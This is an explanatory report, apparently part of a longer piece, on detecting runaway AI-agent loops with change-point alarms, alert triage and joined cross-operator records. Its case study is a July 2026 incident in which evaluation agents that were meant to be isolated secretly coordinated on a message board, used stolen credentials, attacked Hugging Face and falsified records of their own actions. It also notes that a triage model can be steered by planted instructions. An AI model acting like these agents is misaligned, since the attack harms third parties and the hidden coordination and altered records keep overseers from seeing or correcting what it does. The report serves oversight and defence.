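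The test should delay messages rather than reject them. Chen and colleagues sent AI services error messages that asked them to wait ten seconds, and none of the services waited and then retried. OpenAI's tried again too early after one type of error, Anthropic's gave up, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. Failing to slow down is therefore poor evidence of an attack, even though it distinguished attackers from people in the old logs. After another type of error, OpenAI's service sent three to eight requests for a single question, so a test that rejects messages could start a retry storm.

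Errors can also harm a website long after the test. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did not request a repaired page again for about 25 minutes. Even after fetching the working page, it quoted the old error in 70% of trials. In trials lasting up to about 11 hours, Anthropic's service never fetched the page again and kept reporting it as broken.

Delays can also cause problems for users. Holding 10% of messages in half the conversations makes one message in 20 arrive late. At *n* = 0.9, most of the drop appears within about 12 rounds of replies. That takes about a minute if agents answer within five seconds, and few people asking about concert tickets would mind. If replies take an hour, the test takes half a day, and some people could miss out on tickets.

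As with a rate limit, the platform should not hold back cancellations or requests to stop. It should end the test early if agents start resending the held messages. It should then deliver those messages gradually, because releasing them all at once would create another surge.

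## Change-point detection, false alarms and alert fatigue

A platform with thousands of channels cannot run a slowdown test on all of them, so it has to choose which ones to check. Most of the indicators described so far, such as retries per request or orders per sale, produce a stream of readings. The software needs a rule for when a stream has changed enough to interrupt a person.

### Adding up small excesses

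The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading passes a limit. Suppose a channel carries an average of 100 messages a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 130. If the readings follow a normal distribution, ordinary variation will push a reading past the limit about once every 740 minutes. But if the average rises to 110 and stays there, the alarm will take about 44 minutes on average to go off.

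CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, notices such a rise sooner because it adds up many small excesses. After each reading *x*(*t*), it updates a running total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − mean − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The total never falls below zero, so a quiet night can't offset a rise the next morning. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Common settings are half a standard deviation for *k* and five standard deviations for *h*, which are 5 and 50 messages in this channel. In the table, the average rises to about 115 after the fourth minute.

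| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 96 | 108 | 103 | 97 | 114 | 121 | 108 | 117 | 112 | 119 |
| *S* | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 25 | 28 | 40 | 47 | 61 |

The alarm goes off in the tenth minute, although no single reading exceeded 121. CUSUM is closely related to the sequential test for worms, but it never stops monitoring a stream after finding it normal.

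Statisticians describe such a chart by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, gives these values for *k* = 0.5, with *h* and the size of the rise in standard deviations:

| *h* | No rise (false alarm) | Rise of 0.5 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
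| 6 | 2,553 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising *h* from 5 to 6 cuts false alarms by almost two thirds and delays the detection of a one-deviation rise by only two readings. With 1,000 streams and one reading a minute, an *h* of 5 produces about one false alarm a minute, or 1,500 a day. Raising *h* to about 12.3 would reduce this to one a day, but a one-deviation rise would then take 25 minutes to detect. That is fast enough for a loop in which each reply takes an hour, but far too slow for a retry storm.

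CUSUM can also catch a loop that never grows. Ben's mail loop adds six messages a minute, or 0.6 standard deviations in this channel, and the chart with *h* = 5 would catch it in about 26 minutes on average. In a busier channel with a standard deviation of 100, the chart would take more than nine hours. Because the chart also raises a false alarm about every 15 hours, the operator would have little reason to take an alarm from the loop seriously.

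These run lengths hold for independent, normally distributed readings. Message counts vary more when messages trigger one another. At a branching ratio of 0.6, counts over long intervals have a standard deviation 2.5 times as large as they would if messages were independent. An operator that set *k* and *h* using the standard deviation for independent messages would get a false alarm roughly every 16 readings instead of every 931. Operators should therefore measure the variation in their own data.

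Bayesian online change-point detection, which Adams and MacKay described in 2007, gives the probability of a change instead of a yes or no. After each reading, it calculates how likely it is that the last change happened one reading ago, two readings ago, and so on. Suppose it assumes a change at one reading in 1,000, and a new reading is 200 times as likely at a new level as at the old one. The probability of a change then rises from 0.1% to about 17%, and another such reading raises it to 98%. The method also estimates when the change began, which helps people look for the trigger. But it soon treats the new level as the current one, so an operator that ignores the first warning may not get another.

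### When normal changes

Suppose a channel carries 100 messages an hour at night and 300 by day. An operator that compares traffic with the overall average of 200 gets an alarm every morning, but misses a loop that doubles the traffic at night, because that only brings it up to the average. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks solves both problems, except on days with unusual traffic, such as public holidays.

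A software release can permanently change a metric's normal level. If a new version of an agent makes two calls per task instead of one, CUSUM stays in alarm until someone enters a new mean. Muting the alarm after every release is risky because a faulty update can trigger a metastable failure.

The operator can instead give the new version to 5% of its agents and compare them with the other 95% during the same hours. This works well for faults in a single agent. A loop that needs two updated agents is much harder to find this way, because only one random pair in 400 would have both agents updated.

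Steady growth makes any fixed mean out of date, so many detectors continually update the mean they use as a baseline. If the baseline moves 10% of the way towards the latest count each day and traffic grows by 1% a day, traffic settles at 1 + 0.01/0.1, or 1.1, times the baseline. An alarm set at 20% above the baseline then never goes off, even though traffic is 38 times as high after a year. A loop that persists without growing also becomes hard to detect, because the baseline absorbs 96% of the extra traffic within a month.

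An operator can keep an old baseline alongside the moving one and have a person approve any large difference between them. Some indicators, such as the comparison of shares traded with shares ordered, don't need a baseline because their limits don't depend on past traffic.

### How well detectors do on real data

More elaborate detectors watch thousands of measurements at once. A common type uses a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings and treats a large error as a sign of something unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (Islam and Miranskyy, 2026) tests four neural networks and an older method, Isolation Forest, on telemetry (the counts, timings and logs that running systems report about themselves). It sets all thresholds on earlier data and tests on later data, as an operator would have to. A perfect detector scores 100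 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0, but false alarms can push a score below 0.

One group of tests used records of large data-processing jobs with deliberately injected faults. One of the networks scored 95 on a record where normal behaviour stayed much the same, but −159 on a record where normal readings drifted steadily away from those in the training period, even though it had found real faults there. Across all the records from the application that produced the second record, the four networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest scored 47. Islam and Miranskyy conclude that no fixed threshold can work reliably when normal behaviour drifts like this, whatever the detector.

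None of the five scored above zero on data from IBM's cloud console, the website where customers manage their IBM services. Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, got somewhat better results from the same source. The data cover four and a half months, with more than 117,000 measurements every five minutes. The test used about three months of the data, which included 18 incidents.

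| Detector | Incidents caught (of 18) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GRU network | 4 | 121 |
| Improved GRU network | 5 | 66 |
| TimesNet | 6 | 110 |
| Autoformer | 6 | 151 |
| Improved Transformer | 6 | 155 |
| Basic Transformer | 6 | 163 |

The text says the Transformers detected most incidents, but by these counts they missed 12 of 18. That is a more serious failure than one or two false alarms a day, which would be a manageable workload. Dhyani and Mukherjea chose their threshold after comparing results across a range of them, which may partly explain why they did better than Islam and Miranskyy.

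The improved GRU network raised an alarm only if several recent readings looked abnormal, then suppressed further alarms for a while. It also scaled errors so that a few extreme values had less influence. Together, these simple changes cut false alarms by 45% and helped the network detect one more incident. However, waiting for several abnormal readings delays the alarm.

Published rankings offer limited help in choosing a detector. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), Wu and Keogh found the anomalies in many common test sets so obvious that one line of code could identify them. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) also reports wrong labels and unrealistically frequent anomalies.

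For years, researchers also used a scoring rule called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any reading in it. Suppose 10,000 readings contain ten anomalies of 100 readings each, and a program flags 5% of readings at random. The program has a 99% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given anomaly, so the rule credits it with finding nearly all 1,000 abnormal readings. It also wrongly flags about 450 normal ones. Point adjustment raises its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.07 to 0.81.

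Researchers have since introduced stricter measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on 250 data series. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series. With the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 98% under affiliation F1, one of the new measures, but mostly stayed below 10% under measures based on precision and recall. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers disclose how many attempts they made.

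The choice of test data also matters. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors under about a thousand combinations of datasets and settings. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the combinations. They recommend using at least 200 datasets. Their data were tables rather than streams, but the warning applies to close results on other kinds of data too. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), a detector written and refined by a language model took the most first places on a large benchmark for streams. An operator would learn more by running that detector on a few months of the operator's own records and counting the incidents it finds and the alarms it raises per day.

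### When almost every alarm is false

Even a detector far better than those in the IBM tests would raise mostly false alarms, because runaways are rare. Suppose one time window in 100,000 contains a runaway, and a detector catches 99% of runaways and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal windows. Ten million windows would contain 100 runaways, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900 windows, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

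Detecting more runaways would hardly help, because about 99% of alarms would still be false even if the detector caught all 100. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one normal window in 100,000. Nobody knows how often runaways occur among AI agents, so the share of real alarms could be much higher or lower than in this example.

Requiring a second indicator to agree can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. If the second indicator goes off in 90% of runaways and 1% of normal windows, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 89 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. But two indicators that both rise with traffic will often be wrong at the same time. If the second also goes off during half of the first's false alarms, less than 2% of the remaining alarms are real. Combining indicators that fail for different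 reasons therefore works better. One such pair is the message count and the share of messages that a person requested. A burst of concert enquiries raises the count but leaves the share high, so the two indicators don't both go off.

### What too many alarms do to people

Someone who ignored every alarm from the detector in this example would be right 99% of the time. People who get many useless alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. People can also fail to act on a specific warning, as happened with the emails at Knight Capital.

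A flood of alarms can also overwhelm control-room operators. On 24 July 1994, explosions and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists an excessive number of alarms as one reason operators responded less effectively. According to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosions, or one every 2.4 seconds.

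HSE names other causes besides the alarms, including poor maintenance, an unassessed change to the plant, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so fewer alarms alone might not have shown the operators what was wrong.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites the industrial guide EEMUA 191, published by an association of equipment users, which recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It also reports that investigators at an Esso plant counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, over 100 times the recommended steady rate. IChemE, an institution for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The 1,000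 CUSUM charts with *h* = 5 would average almost 11 false alarms in ten minutes, enough to keep one person in an alarm flood most of the time.

Hospitals have a similar problem with false alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Experts checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. These figures don't measure how many real emergencies nurses missed because of the noise.

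It is unclear whether the number of alarms or the share of false ones does more harm. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. asked people to pick out the important alarms from a series in which a new alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds and 2%, 6% or 10% were important. How well people did depended on the rate of alarms but not on the share that were important. However, the participants knew they had to find important alarms, so the experiment cannot show how people behave after months of mostly false ones. Even the slowest rate was far above the industrial target.

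### Grouping alerts

A single retry storm might set off alarms on 200 streams within a few minutes. If the monitoring software groups alarms from streams that use the same service, one person gets one alert with 200 entries. Grouping by time alone is riskier than grouping by service or trace identifier, because an unrelated runaway that begins in the same minute may be added to the same alert.

Grouping alarms across streams can also help with detection. If 1,000 independent streams together produce about one false alarm a minute, eight or more would occur in the same minute only about once in six weeks. An operator could ignore single alarms and alert someone only when at least eight coincide. This fails if the streams share a daily cycle, because a busy morning can set off dozens of alarms at once. It would also miss a loop confined to one channel, such as the exchange on Discord.

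*ClouDens* (2026) combined detectors that each monitored a different subset of a cloud system's measurements, because different subsets revealed different incidents. The chosen combination produced about two alerts a day and 153 false positives in total. Adding detectors usually catches more incidents but also adds false alarms, so an operator has to consider how much time its staff have to check alerts when choosing a combination.

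### Alerts tied to harm

An operator can make its alarms more like a falling price by alerting people only when something goes wrong for users, for instance when answers arrive too late or agents order goods that nobody requested. A large surge that the system handles well then does not trigger an alert.

Suppose an operator accepts that one request in 1,000 may fail over a 30-day month. If 1.44% of requests fail for an hour, that hour uses up 2% of the month's allowance, which might justify waking an engineer. If 0.2% fail, the allowance will last 15 days, and someone can investigate the next morning. The alert depends on how quickly harm accumulates, so a brief fault that affects few people does not trigger one.

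Alerts based on harm come later than those based on queue age or retries, because someone has to be harmed first. They also give little help in finding the cause, and they would not detect two agents that waste a small amount of computing time for weeks. An operator can therefore reserve urgent alerts for harm and have someone review the other indicators once a day. Irreversible actions, such as shipping goods, still need a check before the harm occurs.

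### AI triage

A language model can read each alarm together with the messages behind it and dismiss those that look harmless. If it passes on 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, the roughly 10,100 alarms in the base-rate example fall to about 600. Of these, 16% are real, but the model also dismisses five real runaways.

These error rates may be too optimistic. In tests of CASPIAN, a language model missed more than a quarter of the attacks in one framework. If a triage model passed on false alarms as often as the classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* flagged harmless memories, only about 5% of the remaining alarms would be real. Both tests involved attacks rather than accidental loops, and harmless activity that has already triggered an alarm may be harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary activity.

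A triage model also has weaknesses that a CUSUM chart does not. The messages it reads may contain planted instructions to dismiss the alarm. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may fail to recognize their mistakes. If it questions the agents, its messages add to the traffic and can prolong the loop it is investigating. It should therefore be able to read records but not contact the agents.

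Stanton and colleagues recommended defining alarms better from the start rather than trying to block them once triggered. That advice also suits AI triage, because removing a badly designed alarm requires no extra work at run time and cannot hide a runaway that only a well-designed alarm would catch.

An operator that uses triage has to find out which runaways it misses. Checking dismissed alarms by hand is inefficient, because only five of about 9,500 are real runaways, so a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including one. The operator can instead start harmless test loops and count how many reach a person. If 95 out of 100 do, the true rate for loops of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The test should include slow, steady loops as well as fast-growing ones, because a model that recognises a flood of identical requests may still dismiss two agents exchanging polite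 messages.

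## Who is in a position to see the pattern

An operator can start test loops only among its own agents. But a real loop may pass through the agents of several operators, and each operator may see nothing that would justify an alarm.

Suppose ten operators each receive an average of 1,000 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. An agent at the first operator writes to an agent at the second, which writes to one at the third, and so on until an agent at the tenth writes back to the first. Each step takes six minutes, so the chain completes a loop every hour. If 100 of these chains run at once, every operator receives 100 extra messages an hour, a rise of 10%.

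Chance alone produces a rise that large in about one hour out of six. Because this rise lasts, a CUSUM chart would flag it after about ten hours. But an engineer who investigated would find 100 ordinary messages arriving from one partner and 100 leaving for another. In each operator's own records, every chain appears to start outside and end after one step.

Adding up the ten counts helps somewhat. If the operators' ordinary fluctuations are independent, the total of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 316, so the extra 1,000 messages stand out within an hour. But the total would be the same if the ten operators just had busier customers. To see the loop, someone has to link each message to the one that caused it, across all ten sets of records.

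Some companies already see more than one operator's traffic. A messaging company sees everything sent on its platform, but a chain may move from chat to email to software calls. A company that supplies the language model for all ten operators processes each message twice, as output for one customer and as input for the next, so it could match the two. It would lose track of the chain at any operator that used another supplier, and its contracts may forbid comparing customers' data.

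### The July 2026 incident

A single company can also hold nearly all the records and still miss the pattern, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

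Three hours after the first message on the agents' main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The rate had fallen from about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours to 255 in the next three, so an alarm that required steady growth might not have gone off. The rate later rose again and peaked on 11 July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. About 700 agents took part in all.

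Some of this growth came from outside, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Similarity between the agents also played a part, since some had started a different message board five hours before the main one. But there is good evidence of a cascade. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects for the attack after one of them posted a method that worked.

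### What OpenAI did with the warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when people or monitoring tools noticed something.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the evaluation run |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | Judged that it did not need to stop the evaluation |
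| 5 July | The shared service had failed under the volume of agents' activity | Replaced the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation within six hours |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly identified the message board, but the decision that followed let the activity continue. OpenAI also acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance, so knowledge of the pattern was scattered even within one company.

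Hugging Face detected the attack by using language models to sort its own security signals, and the connections between those signals revealed the intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had logged more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was behind them. In a later account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company describes combining its own logs with the agents' logs from an outside computing service.

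On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' outside storage account in its records. The companies used these matching details to connect their investigations, nine days after the attack began.

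### How far the outside investigation could check this

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is valuable because they read the agents' messages and reasoning themselves, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resemble questions that METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators spent six days on site, had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and worked from data that OpenAI had selected with searches. They estimate that the data covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

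Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that it misled them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They did not examine OpenAI's response to the alerts, so information about it comes mainly from the company.

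### Which indicators would have moved

The simplest indicator was the number of messages between agents. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so the expected number was zero and a single message would have been enough to raise an alarm. Like comparing shares traded with shares ordered, this check needs no baseline. But someone has to recognise the messages among the other entries, and those on the main board made up about 1.2 million of the 20 million entries in that part of the shared service.

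The volume of entries would also have stood out. After a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that less than 5% of the other 18.8 million entries looked like ordinary use of the service. If so, the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use would have produced. This estimate relies on a sample that an AI model chose, but even if it is far off, the excess would have been easy to notice. The service's failure on 4 July was already a warning sign of the high volume.

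Loss of variety was another sign. The agents had many different tasks, yet by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A concentration measure would have shown this, but only if software had sorted the messages by subject.

The branching ratio was harder to measure. Many messages named their sender and recipient, so someone could have counted replies. But the investigators' transcripts had only approximate start and end times for each agent, and OpenAI could not supply the times of individual actions within the time available. The investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.

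OpenAI thus had records of most of what happened, but nobody was computing these counts from them at the time. The company has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

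The change in how staff handle alerts may matter more. They now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June they had found a real message board, so this rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe. If many alerts are hard to resolve in half an hour, the rule will also interrupt a lot of useful work, and staff could grow tired of alerts and dismiss them too readily.

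### What a joined record needs

Each entry in a joined record has to identify the agent and its operator. On OpenAI's message board, agents chose their own names, and the investigators at first mistook one of the names for a phase of a project. Agents can also use stolen credentials, so a website may attribute their actions to the credentials' owner. The operator's network should therefore attach the identifier after a request leaves the agent. Requests that bypass the network will still lack an identifier.

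Each message also needs a trace identifier that stays the same when the chain passes to another operator. The first operator in the ring of ten could then find the loop without seeing anyone else's records, because an identifier it sent out at nine o'clock would come back at ten.

However, the identifier often changes at a company's boundary. If only the fourth operator replaces incoming identifiers with its own, it will still receive its own identifier back an hour later and can recognise the loop. If the eighth operator also replaces them, each receives an identifier that the other created. Neither recognises it, so the two have to compare their lists of which identifier replaced which.

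Operators must also agree on what they are counting. The 1.2 million message entries on OpenAI's board amounted to about 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. If one company counted entries and another counted messages and files, their figures for that board would differ by a factor of about 17. Operators' clocks must also agree, because if they differ by more than six minutes, a reply in the ring can appear to come before the message that prompted it.

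Finally, someone has to collect figures from all the operators. Every hour, each operator could report how many messages came from its own users and how many came from each of the other operators. In the example, the number from users would stay the same while ten flows rose by 100 messages each, from the first operator to the second, from the second to the third, and so on around to the flow from the tenth back to the first. That would be strong evidence of a loop, and the body collecting the figures could then ask for one hour's trace identifiers to confirm it.

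### Standards and proposals in 2026

Part of this already exists for ordinary software. Trace Context, a web standard from the W3C, gives a web request two identifiers, one for the whole chain of requests and one for the call that directly caused it. It was not designed to follow AI agents across companies, and it lets a service at the edge of a network start a new trace. Emails and shared documents would need an equivalent label, and an agent that reads five messages and writes one would need a way to record all five as causes.

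OpenAI plans a common standard for monitoring its research systems and triggers that require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents. These measures cover its own systems. The plan also mentions notifying other affected organisations where appropriate, but this would not reveal a loop before it had harmed someone.

Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. After the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A body that received reports from all these companies might have noticed earlier that the problem was not limited to one of them.

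The law may not fill the gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack. In the United States, a bill introduced in September 2025 lists loss of control as a kind of incident that the Department of Energy may need to evaluate, but evaluating incidents is different from collecting hourly counts. Setting up that kind of collection can take years. Brokers began reporting to the consolidated audit trail for American shares ten years after the crash that prompted it.

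Some researchers are already designing detectors that depend on a joined record. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, tested one on simulated teams of 12 to 15 agents, using about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 in which something went wrong. It tracks the meaning of messages and the "curvature" of each link in the communication network. The curvature between agents *i* and *j* is

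κ = 1 − *W*/*d*

where *d* is the distance between the two agents in the network and *W* is the average distance between their neighbourhoods, matched up as closely as possible. It is positive when two agents communicate mostly with the same others, and negative when their link is a bridge between separate groups. The detector learns how meaning and curvature normally change together, and raises an alarm when they depart from this pattern. Luo and colleagues report that it gave warning several rounds before detectors that used only the messages' content.

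An operator can't calculate this for a link to another company's agent, because it doesn't know who else that agent communicates with. The method also uses the full text of messages, which companies would be reluctant to share. The simulations had all of this information, so they show what might be possible with a combined record, but not whether anyone could assemble one.

### Privacy, secrecy, altered logs and cost

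A record of who contacted whom can be revealing even without any text. For example, a sudden exchange between a carmaker's agents and a battery supplier's agents may indicate a deal. Operators could add a random error of about ten messages to each hourly count. This would make it hard to tell whether any single message was sent, but the rise of 100 would still be clear. However, the error would also hide a slow exchange between two agents, like the one on Discord.

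OpenAI withheld some figures about the July incident as trade secrets. It disclosed only that it had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what share of them joined the board. A receiving body could keep such figures confidential while using them to interpret the counts. Companies may still hesitate to report incidents that could bring legal trouble. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack.

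Agents can also alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. They saw no agent successfully delete or change messages on the board, but they could not rule it out because agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the data.

A joined record offers some protection here, since every message between operators is logged at both ends. If the second operator reports sending 1,100 messages to the third, and the third reports receiving only 1,000, the gap is a warning. This check fails if agents have altered the logs at both ends, or if they communicate through a channel that neither operator records.

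The investigation used free credits worth roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts, so reading everything is expensive. But storing identifiers takes little space. If an entry takes 200 bytes, an operator that receives 1,100 messages an hour needs about 5 megabytes a day.

Sampling reduces the cost and exposes less data, but operators all have to keep the same chains. If each operator independently kept 1% of its messages, the chance of keeping both of two linked messages would be one in 10,000. Operators could preserve complete chains by all keeping the traces whose identifiers end in the same digits. If 100 chains are running, a 1% sample of this kind has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample is almost certain to. If only one chain is running, the 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it.

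### Indications and Warning

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring AI with Indications and Warning, a method intelligence services use to anticipate serious threats. Analysts list behaviours that would signal trouble (indicators), then look for documented cases of them (indications). The proposal has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

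The warning level depends on where and how often these behaviours occur. Level 0 means there are no signs of them, and level 1 means they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, attempts to regain control no longer work.

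This scale would have given little warning if applied to OpenAI's agents alone. On 27 June their behaviour seemed confined to a test, which suggests level 1. Two weeks later it met several of the criteria for level 4. The scale measures how serious the known cases are, but not how fast the activity is growing. It would also rate the loop through ten operators at level 0, because none of the agents needs to deceive anyone or exceed its permissions. Two analysts could assign different levels to the same evidence, because the scale does not define words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" numerically.

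The proposal is more useful for deciding in advance who must act. The institute wants engineers and executives to agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. Such an agreement could have changed the decision of 27 June. A receiving body could keep the levels and add measurable triggers, such as any message between agents that should be isolated, or traffic between operators that grows for several hours while requests from users stay flat.
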